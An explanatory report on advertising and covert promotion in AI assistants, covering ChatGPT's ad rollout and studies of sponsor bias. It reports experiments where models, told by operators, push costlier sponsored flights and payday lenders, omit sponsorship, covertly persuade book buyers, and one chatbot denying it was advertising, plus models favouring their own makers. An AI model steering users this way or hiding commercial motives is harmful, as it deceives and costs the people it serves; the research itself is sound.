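Paid promotion is harder to recognise when it is part of the answer. If an assistant names a brand, or describes it more warmly, because the brand pays the company behind the assistant, and nothing discloses the payment, this is covert promotion. Sponsorship labels are designed for ads that people can see, as *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) points out, but payment could also make an assistant slightly more likely to mention one product than another.

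A model may also favour the company that made it. This could affect its advice on which AI subscription to buy, or its answers about a news story that criticises the company, but not its advice on running shoes.

Finally, a model may recommend famous brands more often because they came up so often in its training text. Nobody pays for this, although large companies benefit from it. To users, it looks the same as covert promotion.

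### How ads came to ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), logged-in adults on the Free and low-cost Go tiers could see them, while subscribers to Plus, Pro and the business and education plans would not. Free users could turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages. OpenAI also ruled out ads for anyone it believed to be under 18, and ads near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics.

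The ad programme grew quickly. OpenAI announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand in March, and by 11 August it had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. At the end of that month, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported ads in over 40 countries, tens of thousands of advertisers and annualised revenue of $1 billion.

OpenAI shortened its list of excluded topics, and by August it allowed some health and finance ads, having changed its rules four times since March (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*). *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, a study by SE Ranking, which sells search-marketing tools, found ads on 28.69% of healthcare prompts in ChatGPT, compared with 2.64% in Google's AI Mode. The study used commercial prompts, so it doesn't show how often ads appear when people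 describe their symptoms.

### How an ad is matched to a conversation

At launch, OpenAI matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they had interacted with. Someone researching recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. By late August, it was asking users to opt in before it personalised ads. Until they do, the ads depend on the current topic, their rough location and their type of device, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*.

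According to *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), advertisers describe the conversations they want to appear in, using up to 280 characters, rather than bidding on keywords as they do in a search engine. They then compete in an auction that considers both price and relevance. Suppose a meal-kit company bids $4 and its ad scores 0.5 for relevance, while a grocer bids $3 and scores 0.8 (invented figures). Multiplying bid by relevance gives the meal kit 2.0 and the grocer 2.4, so the grocer wins. In a second-price auction, it pays only enough to match its rival, which is 2.0 ÷ 0.8, or $2.50. Osmundson reported in October that a custom language model works out what the user wants over several messages and runs these auctions (*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, 2026).

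The matching is imperfect. SE Ranking judged that about one ad in seven had nothing to do with the prompt.

OpenAI does not tell the model that writes the answer which ad is on the screen, according to Stellar Moments' summary of an interview with the company. Users can press a button to ask ChatGPT about an ad, which then enters the conversation like any other link. AI Beat (2026) describes an outsider's analysis of ChatGPT's web traffic, in which ads arrived in the same data stream as the answer but as separate objects. This fits OpenAI's account, but the analysis cannot show what influenced the answer before it reached the browser.

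### What answer independence promises

Answer independence is OpenAI's promise that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." OpenAI may still use the conversation to choose which ad to show. It also promises to label ads and keep them visually separate, and it lists independent answers among the things that "will always remain true".

The promise covers advertisers' influence but not all of OpenAI's commercial interests. OpenAI's *Advertise in ChatGPT* offers businesses access to people as they "compare choices, and make decisions". A company that sells that access earns more if conversations turn to shopping more often, even if advertisers don't influence any answers. There is no evidence that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to steer conversations this way, but doing so would not clearly break the promise.

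Commissions raise a similar problem. Before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview quoted by DesignRush that the company would never take money to change a product's placement but might charge an affiliate fee of about 2% on purchases. At that rate, OpenAI would earn $20 on a $1,000 flight, $10 on a $500 one, and nothing from sellers outside the scheme, so it would have a financial stake in the recommendation even though nobody had paid for placement.

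The format of the ads can also change. According to Growl, a marketing company's blog, The Information reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was considering sponsored content within answers, such as mentioning Sephora to someone who asked about mascara. OpenAI launched ads in separate boxes instead, but *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) noted that the company had reserved the right to add new formats and new ways for businesses to interact with users. In August it said it would explore "more native ways" to do this, and by October it was testing ads that appear while ChatGPT processes a request, according to *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026). These ads can leave the answer unchanged, so this is not a breach. But the more ads blend into the conversation, the less users can rely on position to recognise them.

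### Ads at other companies

Google shows ads above, below and, in some markets, within AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found from the companies' documentation that advertisers don't bid separately for these places, because Google fills them from existing search and shopping campaigns. Google chooses the ad using both the user's query and the generated answer, according to company material cited in *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026). An ad can therefore match an answer closely without having influenced it. *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) reported that, by November 2026, ads in Google's AI answers were concentrated in clothing and electronics.

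Microsoft also shows ads from existing campaigns in its assistant, Copilot, and uses signals from the conversation to make them more relevant. Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads across its other services. Someone who asks Meta AI about hiking might see no ad beside the answer but later see boots advertised on Instagram.

Elon Musk said in August 2025 that advertisers would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from Grok, the assistant made by his company xAI. This would bring paid products closer to being part of the answer than ChatGPT's ad boxes do. Amazon's assistant, Rufus, recommends goods on Amazon's own site, so Amazon can profit from an answer that contains no ad. Perplexity, an AI search company, introduced sponsored follow-up questions in November 2024 but has since given up advertising. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep its assistant,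 Claude, free of ads. Having no ads removes one motive for biased answers, but a company without advertisers still has its own products and reputation to protect.

### An audit of ChatGPT's ads

The first detailed study of ads in ChatGPT, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, appeared on 5 August 2026. Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa created 91 accounts that simulated users from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-ups. They used the accounts to put 335 prompts to ChatGPT in more than 127,000 conversations and received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. About 57% of the ads came from retail and information companies.

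Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods received more ads. The odds of seeing an ad fell by 2% for each additional $1,000 of median household income. If that rate holds across the income range, an account from a neighbourhood where the median income was $50,000 higher had about 36% of the odds (0.98^50). The researchers could not tell whether this came from advertisers' targeting, OpenAI's system or the conversations themselves. They found no significant difference by race, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

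The audit also found that ChatGPT kept ads clearly separate from its answers. This supports OpenAI's promise about labels and layout, but it doesn't show whether advertising influences the answers, since an answer can favour an advertiser even when the ad appears in a separate box below it. To test this, researchers would have to compare answers to the same question when a company was advertising and when it wasn't.

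SE Ranking's study comes slightly closer to testing whether advertisers influence answers. In 96.37% of ad placements, the answer did not cite the advertiser as a source, so companies don't seem to routinely gain citations by buying ads. The other 3.63% are not proof of influence, because ChatGPT might have cited those companies anyway. An answer can also recommend a brand without citing it.

### When an operator's instructions favour a sponsor

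Language models also run inside other companies' products, such as travel sites. The company that deploys the model, called its operator, gives it instructions that users normally don't see. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when those instructions favour a sponsor.

In the first experiment, 23 models acted as flight-booking assistants. Their instructions encouraged, but did not require, them to favor certain airlines whose tickets earned the operator a commission. Each model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user. They chose the sponsored airlines at random, so a model's bias toward a famous airline could not explain the results.

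Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In a second experiment, the user asked to book a flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor, and the researchers recorded whether the model mentioned a sponsored alternative. In a third experiment, a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the sponsor was a payday lender, which offers short-term loans at very high cost. The table shows the results for five of the models.

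| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Brought up a sponsored flight unasked | Left out that it was sponsored | Recommended the payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 37% | At least 60% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 71% | 69% | At least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 70% | At least 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 74% | 98% | 0–1% |

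The two middle columns average the paper's results across types of user and reasoning settings. The figures for leaving out the sponsorship cover only the cases where the model brought up the sponsored flight. Some numbers are uncertain because the paper's text and tables disagree. In the text, for example, Claude brought up the sponsored flight 28–50% of the time.

No model did well on every measure. Claude was the least likely of the five to recommend the expensive flight and almost never recommended the lender, but when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it hardly ever disclosed the sponsorship. Grok promoted sponsored flights most strongly and disclosed the sponsorship most often. The researchers found no false statements about the flights in any model's answers, so a user who checked the facts would have found no errors.

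The models also treated users differently. They recommended the expensive flight 64% of the time to users whose occupation or circumstances suggested wealth, and 49% of the time to those who seemed poorer. To find out what the models were responding to, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth and the size of the commission, and fitted this equation:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra price ÷ user's wealth) + γ × commission

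Here α is the model's basic lean towards the sponsor, and β and γ are the weights it gives to the user's cost and the operator's earnings. Nearly all the models had a moderate or strong basic lean, and most also gave weight to the user's cost. The size of the commission had a less consistent effect. This suggests that the models were mostly responding to the request to favour a sponsor, rather than calculating what each sale would earn.

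View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a travel blog's response to the study, objects that the study shows only that language models follow instructions. It adds that the cheapest flight isn't always the best, since a wealthy traveller may gladly pay more for a better airline. Both objections are partly valid for the first experiment. They don't explain the payday loan results, because in that experiment the instructions told models to promote the lender only when this was necessary for the user's benefit. A model that followed them carefully would have left the lender out, as Claude did.

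The same condition applied when users asked for help with a mathematics problem and the sponsor was a study service. Every model solved the problem, so the user didn't need the service. Grok 4.1 Fast still mentioned it in 47% of answers and Claude in 25%, while GPT-5.1 never did.

The blog is right that the experiments don't show ChatGPT, Claude or Grok steering their own users. Wu and colleagues wrote the models' instructions themselves, and OpenAI says it keeps all ads away from the model. The results show that an operator could get a model to steer users, sometimes without the operator intending it. Telling a model to act only in the customer's interest reduced sponsored recommendations in many cases, but even with that instruction, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

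*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments with twelve models and put GPT-3.5's basic lean within four percentage points of the original figure, which makes it less likely that the original result was a fluke. But companies have since replaced all the models in the table, and those models differed so much from one another that the results may not hold for their successors.

### Paid items that arrive through tools

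An assistant can pass on a paid recommendation even if its maker and operator have taken no money. Many assistants call outside tools, such as a shopping search, and read the results before they answer. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) looked for ads in tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting assistants to outside services.

Ads were rare. Of 101,363 openly accessible tool servers, 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of them, and 226 of these returned ads in response to test queries. But only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads were explicitly labeled as sponsored, and 42.2% gave none of the five kinds of disclosure the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name. Many were ordinary product links that earned the tool's owner a commission. The researchers did not measure what assistants went on to tell users, but even an honest assistant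 would have trouble disclosing a payment that its tool had concealed.

### Favour for the model's own maker

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models play down bad news about the companies that built them. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked three models from each company to discuss them, using 25 differently worded prompts. They then scored how favourable each response was to the company in the story. Since all 21 models discussed all seven companies, they could separate favouritism from a model's generally cheerful tone.

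Finke and Casper found strong evidence that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable about their own makers than otherwise expected (p < 0.00001 for each). They found no such evidence for Google, Meta or Alibaba. The Alibaba result is less certain because the study included only about a dozen stories about the company. When choosing the stories, the researchers had a Google model rate how damaging they were, which might have affected the comparison for Google.

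The largest effect was xAI's, at 0.15 on a scale where 0 means no favouritism and 1 means a model is entirely favourable about its maker and entirely unfavourable about everyone else. No usable model would come close to 1, so 0.15 is a larger effect than it seems, but most users would not notice it in a single conversation. The published examples are more blatant because the researchers picked the most extreme ones. In one, Claude advised "Keep your subscription" to a customer who had waited over a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem.

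This behaviour conflicts with some of the companies' stated aims. OpenAI's published rules forbid its models from steering users through selective emphasis, and under Anthropic's, Claude should not privilege Anthropic's interests when deciding how to help. Finke and Casper consider whether the companies trained their models to do this, caused it by accident, or produced models that developed a goal nobody intended. An accident seems plausible, for example if a company trains a model on many documents that describe the company's good intentions, but the experiment cannot distinguish between the three explanations.

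Models can also favour their makers' products. *The Quiet Bundling*, by Free Systems, had coding assistants write software that needed to call a language model and let them choose the provider. Claude chose Anthropic's software kit more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time. When the researchers told each assistant that the rival's product was better, Codex mostly switched but Claude mostly didn't. An assistant may be most familiar with its own maker's software and write more reliable code with it. That is a reasonable ground for choosing it by default, but a weaker one for keeping it after being told the alternative is better.

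### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can check whether ads carry labels, where they appear and who receives them. They can also write instructions for models and see how the models respond, as Wu and colleagues did. But they cannot see the instructions a company uses in its own product, how it trained the model, or who paid for what. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that without access to training, users cannot audit whether a company has subtly adjusted its answers to favour a product.

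A user who asks once or twice would never notice a small effect of advertising on an assistant's answers, but researchers could detect one by collecting enough answers. An advertiser could switch its ChatGPT campaign on and off at random while researchers kept asking the same shopping questions. Suppose the brand appears in 20% of answers when the campaign is off and 22% when it is on. Researchers would need about 6,500 answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible, since the audit of ChatGPT's ads ran more than 127,000 conversations.

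A consistent difference would be strong evidence that OpenAI had broken its promise. Finding no difference would be less conclusive, because the test covers only one advertiser and only influence that starts and stops with a campaign. If a company had trained its model to favour all its major advertisers, the bias would be there whether or not a campaign was running. It would also be hard to distinguish from a preference for famous brands, since the largest advertisers are often famous. Researchers would need the company's training records and its contracts with advertisers to settle that question.

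## Can users tell when an assistant is promoting something?

Two experiments have tested how much promotion people notice when they can see only their own conversation, as users do. In both, researchers told a chatbot what to promote inside its answers, a practice OpenAI says it doesn't use in ChatGPT. The results therefore concern what covert promotion could achieve, not the labelled ad boxes that ChatGPT users see now.

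### Choosing a book with a biased assistant

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers' software secretly assigned sponsored status to a random fifth of the books participants saw, so the sponsored books were as good as the rest on average.

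Each participant used one of five versions of the shop, with about 400 people in each. In the four chat versions, participants told an assistant what they wanted, and it searched the catalogue and showed them five books at a time, one of them sponsored. The assistant ran on one of five models, three American (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2) and two Chinese (Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek v3.2).

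| Version of the shop | What participants saw | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A results page with unlabelled sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chat, placement only | Books with neutral descriptions, the sponsored one first | 26.8% |
| Chat, persuasion | Descriptions that the model wrote to sell the sponsored book | 61.2% |
| Chat, labelled persuasion | The same, with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
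| Chat, hidden persuasion | Descriptions by a model with orders to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% |

Persuasion more than doubled how often people chose sponsored books, but putting those books first made little difference. Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. The rate in search was not significantly higher than that, and the rate in the placement-only chat did not differ significantly from the rate in search.

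With the label and warning, it was 5.7 points lower. This difference was not statistically significant, but the data are also compatible with a fall of up to 15 points. Salvi and colleagues ran the labelled version two to three weeks after the unlabelled one, so differences between the two sets of participants may have affected this comparison.

Salvi and colleagues stress that the rate with persuasion was nearly three times the rate in traditional search. But the search page in their experiment contained no sales talk, whereas companies usually write their own search ads. It is therefore unclear how much of the effect required a conversation and how much came from good advertising copy. Salvi and colleagues attribute the effect more to the models' persuasiveness than to the chat format.

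All five models could persuade participants. In the unlabelled persuasion version, the share who chose a sponsored book ranged from 48% with GPT-5.2 to 68% with Claude Opus 4.5. None of the differences between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but each model had only about 80 participants in this version, too few to detect a moderate difference.

The models wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on the others, and they often tied it to tastes the participant had mentioned. They rarely made claims that the catalogue contradicted. The best predictors of success were in how they described the competing books, such as adding caveats or describing them flatly. These are only correlations, because the models' tactics varied with the conversation, but they suggest why the steering was hard to see. A remark that a rival book starts slowly sounds candid,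 and the user can't tell that the model might have praised the same book if it had been sponsored.

### Failing to notice and failing to name the product

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the assistant's (or search page's) recommendations. Those who said yes then picked out the books they thought had been favoured. Their detection score was the share of those books that were sponsored, and anyone who said no scored zero.

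The average score therefore combines how many people noticed a bias with how well those people identified the product. In the persuasion version, 22.3% noticed a bias, and on average 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored:

0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 17.9%

| Version of the shop | Noticed any bias | Correct share of books named, among those who noticed | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
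| Chat, placement only | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Chat, labelled persuasion | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Chat, hidden persuasion | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

The low scores under persuasion came mostly from people who noticed no bias. Those who noticed one usually knew which book the assistant was promoting.

Some of the people who reported a bias were probably guessing. About 11% of participants reported one in the search and placement-only versions, but they often named the wrong books. With hidden persuasion, 14.6% reported a bias, which is not significantly higher. These participants mostly named the right book, however, so a few of them had detected the promotion. The models had toned down their promotion to avoid suspicion, for example by cutting the extra length of sponsored descriptions from 67 words to 29. This also made them less persuasive.

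In the persuasion version, 61.2% of participants chose a sponsored book and 22.3% noticed a bias. Even if everyone who noticed a bias also chose a sponsored book, at least 38.9% of participants chose one and reported no bias. The assistant did not sway all of these participants, since about 27% of people chose a sponsored book when it merely came first.

The score for the labelled version is harder to interpret because the survey asked about bias, not advertising. Salvi and colleagues write that nearly two in three participants failed to identify the promoted products despite the warning and the labels. But someone who had read the label might have considered an openly declared promotion fair and answered no, and would then not have been asked to name the product. So 35.1% is a poor estimate of how many people saw the labels. The researchers offer a related explanation, that participants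 saw which books were sponsored but didn't take this into account when judging the assistant's advice.

### Keep the book or take a dollar

Participants could also swap their book for a $1 bonus. They decided once before learning the purpose of the experiment, and again after the researchers told them about the sponsorship and which books it covered.

| Version of the shop | Kept the book, before | Kept the book, after | Change in points |
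|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 33.1% | 31.8% | −1.2 |
| Chat, placement only | 30.3% | 27.0% | −3.2 |
| Chat, persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% | −5.2 |
| Chat, labelled persuasion | 38.8% | 33.8% | −5.0 |
| Chat, hidden persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% | −5.2 |

Before the debriefing, the differences between versions were small enough to be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had genuinely convinced people, who would otherwise have given up the books more readily. However, most participants in every version preferred a dollar to a book, even though books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, so any conviction was weak. The sponsored books were also picked at random from titles that matched the request, so a participant who took one instead of another book on the list probably lost little. In the flight experiments by Wu and colleagues, by contrast, the sponsored ticket cost nearly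 twice as much as the alternative.

Learning the truth changed few decisions. In the persuasion version, 26 of the about 152 people who had kept their book now took the dollar, while five people switched from the dollar to the book. In the search version, 10 of about 133 gave up their book and five switched the other way. The drop may have been larger among people who had taken the assistant's sponsored suggestion, because these figures also include people who had chosen an unsponsored book and so had less reason to reconsider.

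Salvi and colleagues suggest that the trust built by dialogue may be "uniquely fragile" once people learn of a commercial motive, but their figures support a narrower claim. Trust fell about four points more after a persuasive chat than after search, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It fell only two points more after a chat with neutral descriptions than after search, which could easily be chance. People may have been reacting to the persuasion more than to the conversation.

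Even participants who had received a warning and seen labels were less willing to keep their book after the debriefing. They may not have taken in the warning, or they may have learned more from the debriefing, since it presented the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI.

### Ads woven into everyday answers

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studied promotion in a general-purpose chatbot, where people may not expect a sales pitch the way they might in a bookshop. The study, published in a journal in 2025 as *Ads That Talk Back*, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced.

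The 179 participants believed they were assessing a chatbot's personality. They used it to write a review, plan an event and draft a cover letter, then did a task of their own with it and used it freely for a few minutes. Each person used one of the two models, with no ads, hidden ads or labelled ads, which made six groups of about 30.

To place an ad, the researchers' software identified the topic of the conversation and built a profile of the user from their messages. It then randomly picked one of ten products for that topic, and the model worked it into the answer. A user who asked for a diet and exercise routine might read that MyFitnessPal was a good way to count calories. In the labelled groups, a small "Sponsored" link appeared below each answer that contained an ad.

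In the ad groups, 67% to 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant wrote, "I did notice coursera and linkedIn but never felt it was sponsored", and assumed the chatbot had named them because they were popular and trustworthy. This assumption was reasonable, because language models do mention famous brands without payment.

About half of the people in the labelled groups did not notice the label. The 2024 paper describes them as not noticing any ads, and *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses* (Tang and Shin, 2026) gives a similar account. The figure comes from a survey question about whether people had noticed or clicked on any "sponsored" buttons. Someone could miss a small link in the corner and still suspect that the chatbot was advertising, so the figure is better evidence that the label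 was easy to miss than that half of the participants suspected nothing.

Before the survey turned to advertising, participants who used GPT-4o with hidden ads gave the chatbot the highest scores of any group for credibility, helpfulness, convincingness and relevance, possibly in part because some of them mistook the product links for references. "It seemed to pull information from credible sources," one wrote. Random citations had a similar effect on trust in the experiment by Ding and colleagues. Participants who used GPT-4o with labelled ads gave lower ratings than those with hidden ads, but still rated the chatbot as more helpful and credible than people who saw no ads did. The pattern did not hold for GPT-3.5, which often placed ads clumsily. Each group had about 30 people, so small differences between ratings may be due to chance.

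Tang and Shin find these ratings worrying because the ads made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse at many tasks. The 2024 paper gives weaker evidence of this. Ads changed a model's scores by no more than one percentage point on four of six standard tests, and lowered them by two to three points on the other two. In a separate test of conversation, an AI judge scored the answers with ads lower in every category. The users' higher ratings therefore don't prove that the answers were better, but the ads reduced the model's accuracy only slightly.

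### What people did when they noticed

Participants who recognised the ads mostly responded by talking to the chatbot. About 18 asked it something related to the advertising, while at most four clicked on the "Sponsored" link. One asked, "What? are you advertising products to me?" and another told it to "remove the portion about nike, please." GPT-4o tended to stop mentioning the product when users grew frustrated, but GPT-3.5 struggled to do so.

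Users could not rely on the chatbot to tell them whether it was advertising. When one participant asked whether somebody was paying it to advertise, it said no. This was technically true, because no real company had paid for the ads, but the participant later complained, "It LIED to me." In the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues had told the models in the unlabelled persuasion versions never to reveal the sponsorship.

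Others objected to how the ads affected the work they had asked for. One participant who had requested a cover letter found that the chatbot had praised Canva, a design tool, as if the applicant used it. In the whole study, 22 participants said that ads and product placement had lowered their trust in the chatbot, and some felt angry or tricked. But Tang and colleagues observed that most participants began to view the ads negatively only when the survey asked about products and advertising, so the complaints may overstate how much the ads had bothered people during the conversation.

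### From sponsored articles to sponsored advice

People had trouble recognising promotion long before AI assistants existed. Native advertising is paid content that imitates the material around it, such as a sponsored article in the style of a newspaper. In *Going Native*, Wojdynski and Evans (2016) studied how the position and wording of the disclosure label affect whether readers recognise such an article as advertising. Many people also struggle to pick out ads among search results, according to earlier research that Salvi and colleagues cite.

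In the book experiment, too, participants who used the search page almost never identified the sponsored books. But those books gained few readers from their position, while the assistant steered many people towards the books it promoted. Conversation may be riskier than older formats even if people notice promotion equally often in both, because the promotion they miss in conversation can affect their choices more.

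A sponsored article is also separate from the content around it, so a publisher can label it, a reader can skip it, and an ad blocker can sometimes remove it. In an assistant's answer, the paid part may be the order of the options or a doubt raised about a competitor, which a reader can't separate from the rest of the answer. The assistant can also match the promotion to what the user has just said. If someone mentions that they loved a slow, sad novel and the assistant presents a sponsored book as another slow, sad novel, the promotion looks like attentive service.

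For this reason, Tang and colleagues compare ads in chatbots to promotion by influencers, who recommend products to followers who feel they know them. But an influencer's followers all get the same pitch and can discuss it with each other, while two users of an assistant may get different pitches for the same product.

People recognise promotion when it is blatant. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative design in chatbots, participants saw an assistant recommend specific Amazon products for better sleep when nobody had asked for products. They overwhelmingly recognised this as manipulative advertising. A product that doesn't belong in the answer gives users a cue. Promotion is much harder to spot when users have asked for a recommendation and expect to hear about products.

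Tang and Shin advise users to look for words such as "sponsored", to be wary of little-known brands and to watch for sudden changes of tone. These checks should catch clumsy ads, but they would have helped little with the unlabelled books, because every title came from lists of popular books and the assistant's job was to recommend books. Being wary of little-known brands also favours large advertisers, whose products an assistant can mention without surprising anyone. It could lead a user to reject an honest recommendation of a small company's product.

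### Higher stakes and longer use

People have more reason to compare options when buying a laptop or choosing a loan than when picking a free eBook, and they may discover that the assistant left out a better one. Participants in the book experiment couldn't compare the books this way, because the researchers had asked them not to look them up online. A covert sales pitch may therefore work less well for an expensive purchase than it did in the experiment. But people can't easily check everything that matters about an expensive product, and a real advertiser could target the users most likely to want it, whereas the experiment promoted books at random.

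Both experiments also consisted of a single session, typically about 11 minutes for the books and 28 for the chatbot. Over months, users might notice a brand that keeps coming up. One participant in the chatbot study noticed within the session, pointing out that the chatbot had mentioned the same company three times and asking whether it was a "spokesbot". But the researchers had set the chatbot to include an ad whenever the product was even remotely relevant, so a company that advertised less often would be harder to catch. Longer use could also make people less watchful if the assistant's other advice turned out well.

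Most participants had little reason to suspect promotion. Only those in the labelled book group were warned in advance, and the chatbot study used a cover story to hide that it was about advertising. Three quarters of the people in the book experiment were familiar with AI assistants, using them at least a few times a week. Participants had also agreed to take part in studies involving deception, which may have put some on their guard. Salvi and colleagues expect people to detect more covert promotion as they learn that assistants can sell things.

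More suspicious users would not necessarily be better at detecting promotion. A user who assumes every brand name is an advertisement will catch all the paid ones but be wrong about the rest. To measure whether users can tell the difference, researchers need to know how often users see bias in an assistant that has none. The bookshop study lacks this baseline because every version of the bookshop promoted something. The closest substitute is the placement-only chat, in which the descriptions were neutral. About one in nine participants in that chat reported a bias, and most of the books they identified as promoted were not sponsored.

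## What does a suspected commercial motive do to trust?

A user who suspects that an assistant is selling something may question what its answers leave out, even if everything in them is true. For example, a user who is told that a hotel is five minutes from the beach might take this as advice and plan around it. If they think the hotel paid for the mention, they may instead wonder whether the five minutes are by car and which hotels the answer omitted.

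The standard explanation for this change is persuasion knowledge, people's awareness of an attempt to influence them, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright described in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994). *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads* (Erickson, 2025) summarises later research, which found that people who know someone is trying to persuade them are more sceptical of the message and its source, making advertising less effective.

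Erickson therefore worries more about ads inside answers, which may not prompt this scepticism, than about banner ads, which people can recognise. He describes a "fake friend dilemma", in which users believe that an assistant is acting in their interest while it serves other goals. His paper argues this point without testing it in an experiment, and he staged its examples by prompting ChatGPT. In one, a user with symptoms of depression receives otherwise ordinary advice that includes a "refreshing Pepsi".

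### Why a motive can do more damage than a mistake

In Mayer and colleagues' terms, a mistake reflects badly on an assistant's ability, while hidden promotion reflects badly on its benevolence and integrity. Mistakes also tend to go in different directions. An assistant that often misremembers laptop prices will sometimes make the cheap model look better and sometimes the expensive one, so a user who asks several times may get a roughly fair picture. If a manufacturer is paying for favourable answers, the distortions all favour that manufacturer, and asking again doesn't help.

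Good performance is also poor evidence of good motives. In the following example, all the figures are invented. A user is 95% sure that an assistant is impartial. They ask how to get coffee out of a carpet, and the answer recommends a particular brand of vacuum cleaner. An impartial assistant would make such an odd product mention 2% of the time, and one that somebody is steering would make it 40% of the time. After one mention:

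chance that it is impartial = (0.95 × 0.02) ÷ (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.40) ≈ 49%

A second odd mention would lower the figure to about 5%.

Correct answers do not restore trust lost to a suspected commercial motive. A steered assistant would name the capital of Peru correctly just as often as an impartial one, so a right answer does not change the odds that the assistant is steered. Even a thousand right answers would have no effect, whereas in the earlier example about accuracy, 15 in a row repaired the damage from one error.

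Evidence can change the user's mind only if it is more likely from one type of assistant than the other. Suppose the user keeps asking questions where an odd mention could appear, and none does. Each clean answer multiplies the odds that the assistant is impartial by 0.98 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6, so six of them bring the user's confidence back to almost 95%. This assumes that a steered assistant would keep promoting things clumsily. If the user thinks its owner has made the promotion subtler, a clean answer is equally likely from either type, and their confidence stays at 49%.

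A company's denial has a similar weakness, because a guilty company would probably deny the accusation too. People still seem to give denials some weight, since in Kim and colleagues' experiment denial worked better than apology when the accusation was cheating. Real users may also adjust less than the formula requires, as they did when judging accuracy.

### Revealing a chatbot's instructions

The clearest experiment on revealed motives concerns politics rather than shopping. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. The researchers introduced the chatbot as outreach from a campaign for that policy. They instructed it to persuade with facts and evidence, but not to reveal that persuasion was its goal. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before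 and after talking to it.

One group saw no label. Another saw a card before the chat, and a banner during it, stating that the content was AI-generated. For the last group, the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its aim.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
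| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

Revealing the aim and instructions cut persuasion by 6.8 points, or roughly half, compared with the plain label. The plain label had no detectable effect, and the data rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. This is probably because at least 98% of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they had been talking to an AI. The result matters for regulation because, since 2 August 2026, a rule in the European Union's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but not what the system is trying to achieve.

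The experiment did not include a trust questionnaire, but its other measures also suggest lower trust. Participants who knew the chatbot's aim scored 0.71 points higher on a seven-point measure of persuasion knowledge than those who saw the plain label. They also rated the conversation as more manipulative and the chatbot about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale, thought worse of the campaign behind it, and supported stronger penalties. They were hardly any angrier, though, and after the two compulsory messages they wrote slightly more than the group without a label, which suggests that people who discover a motive are more likely to argue back than to leave in anger.

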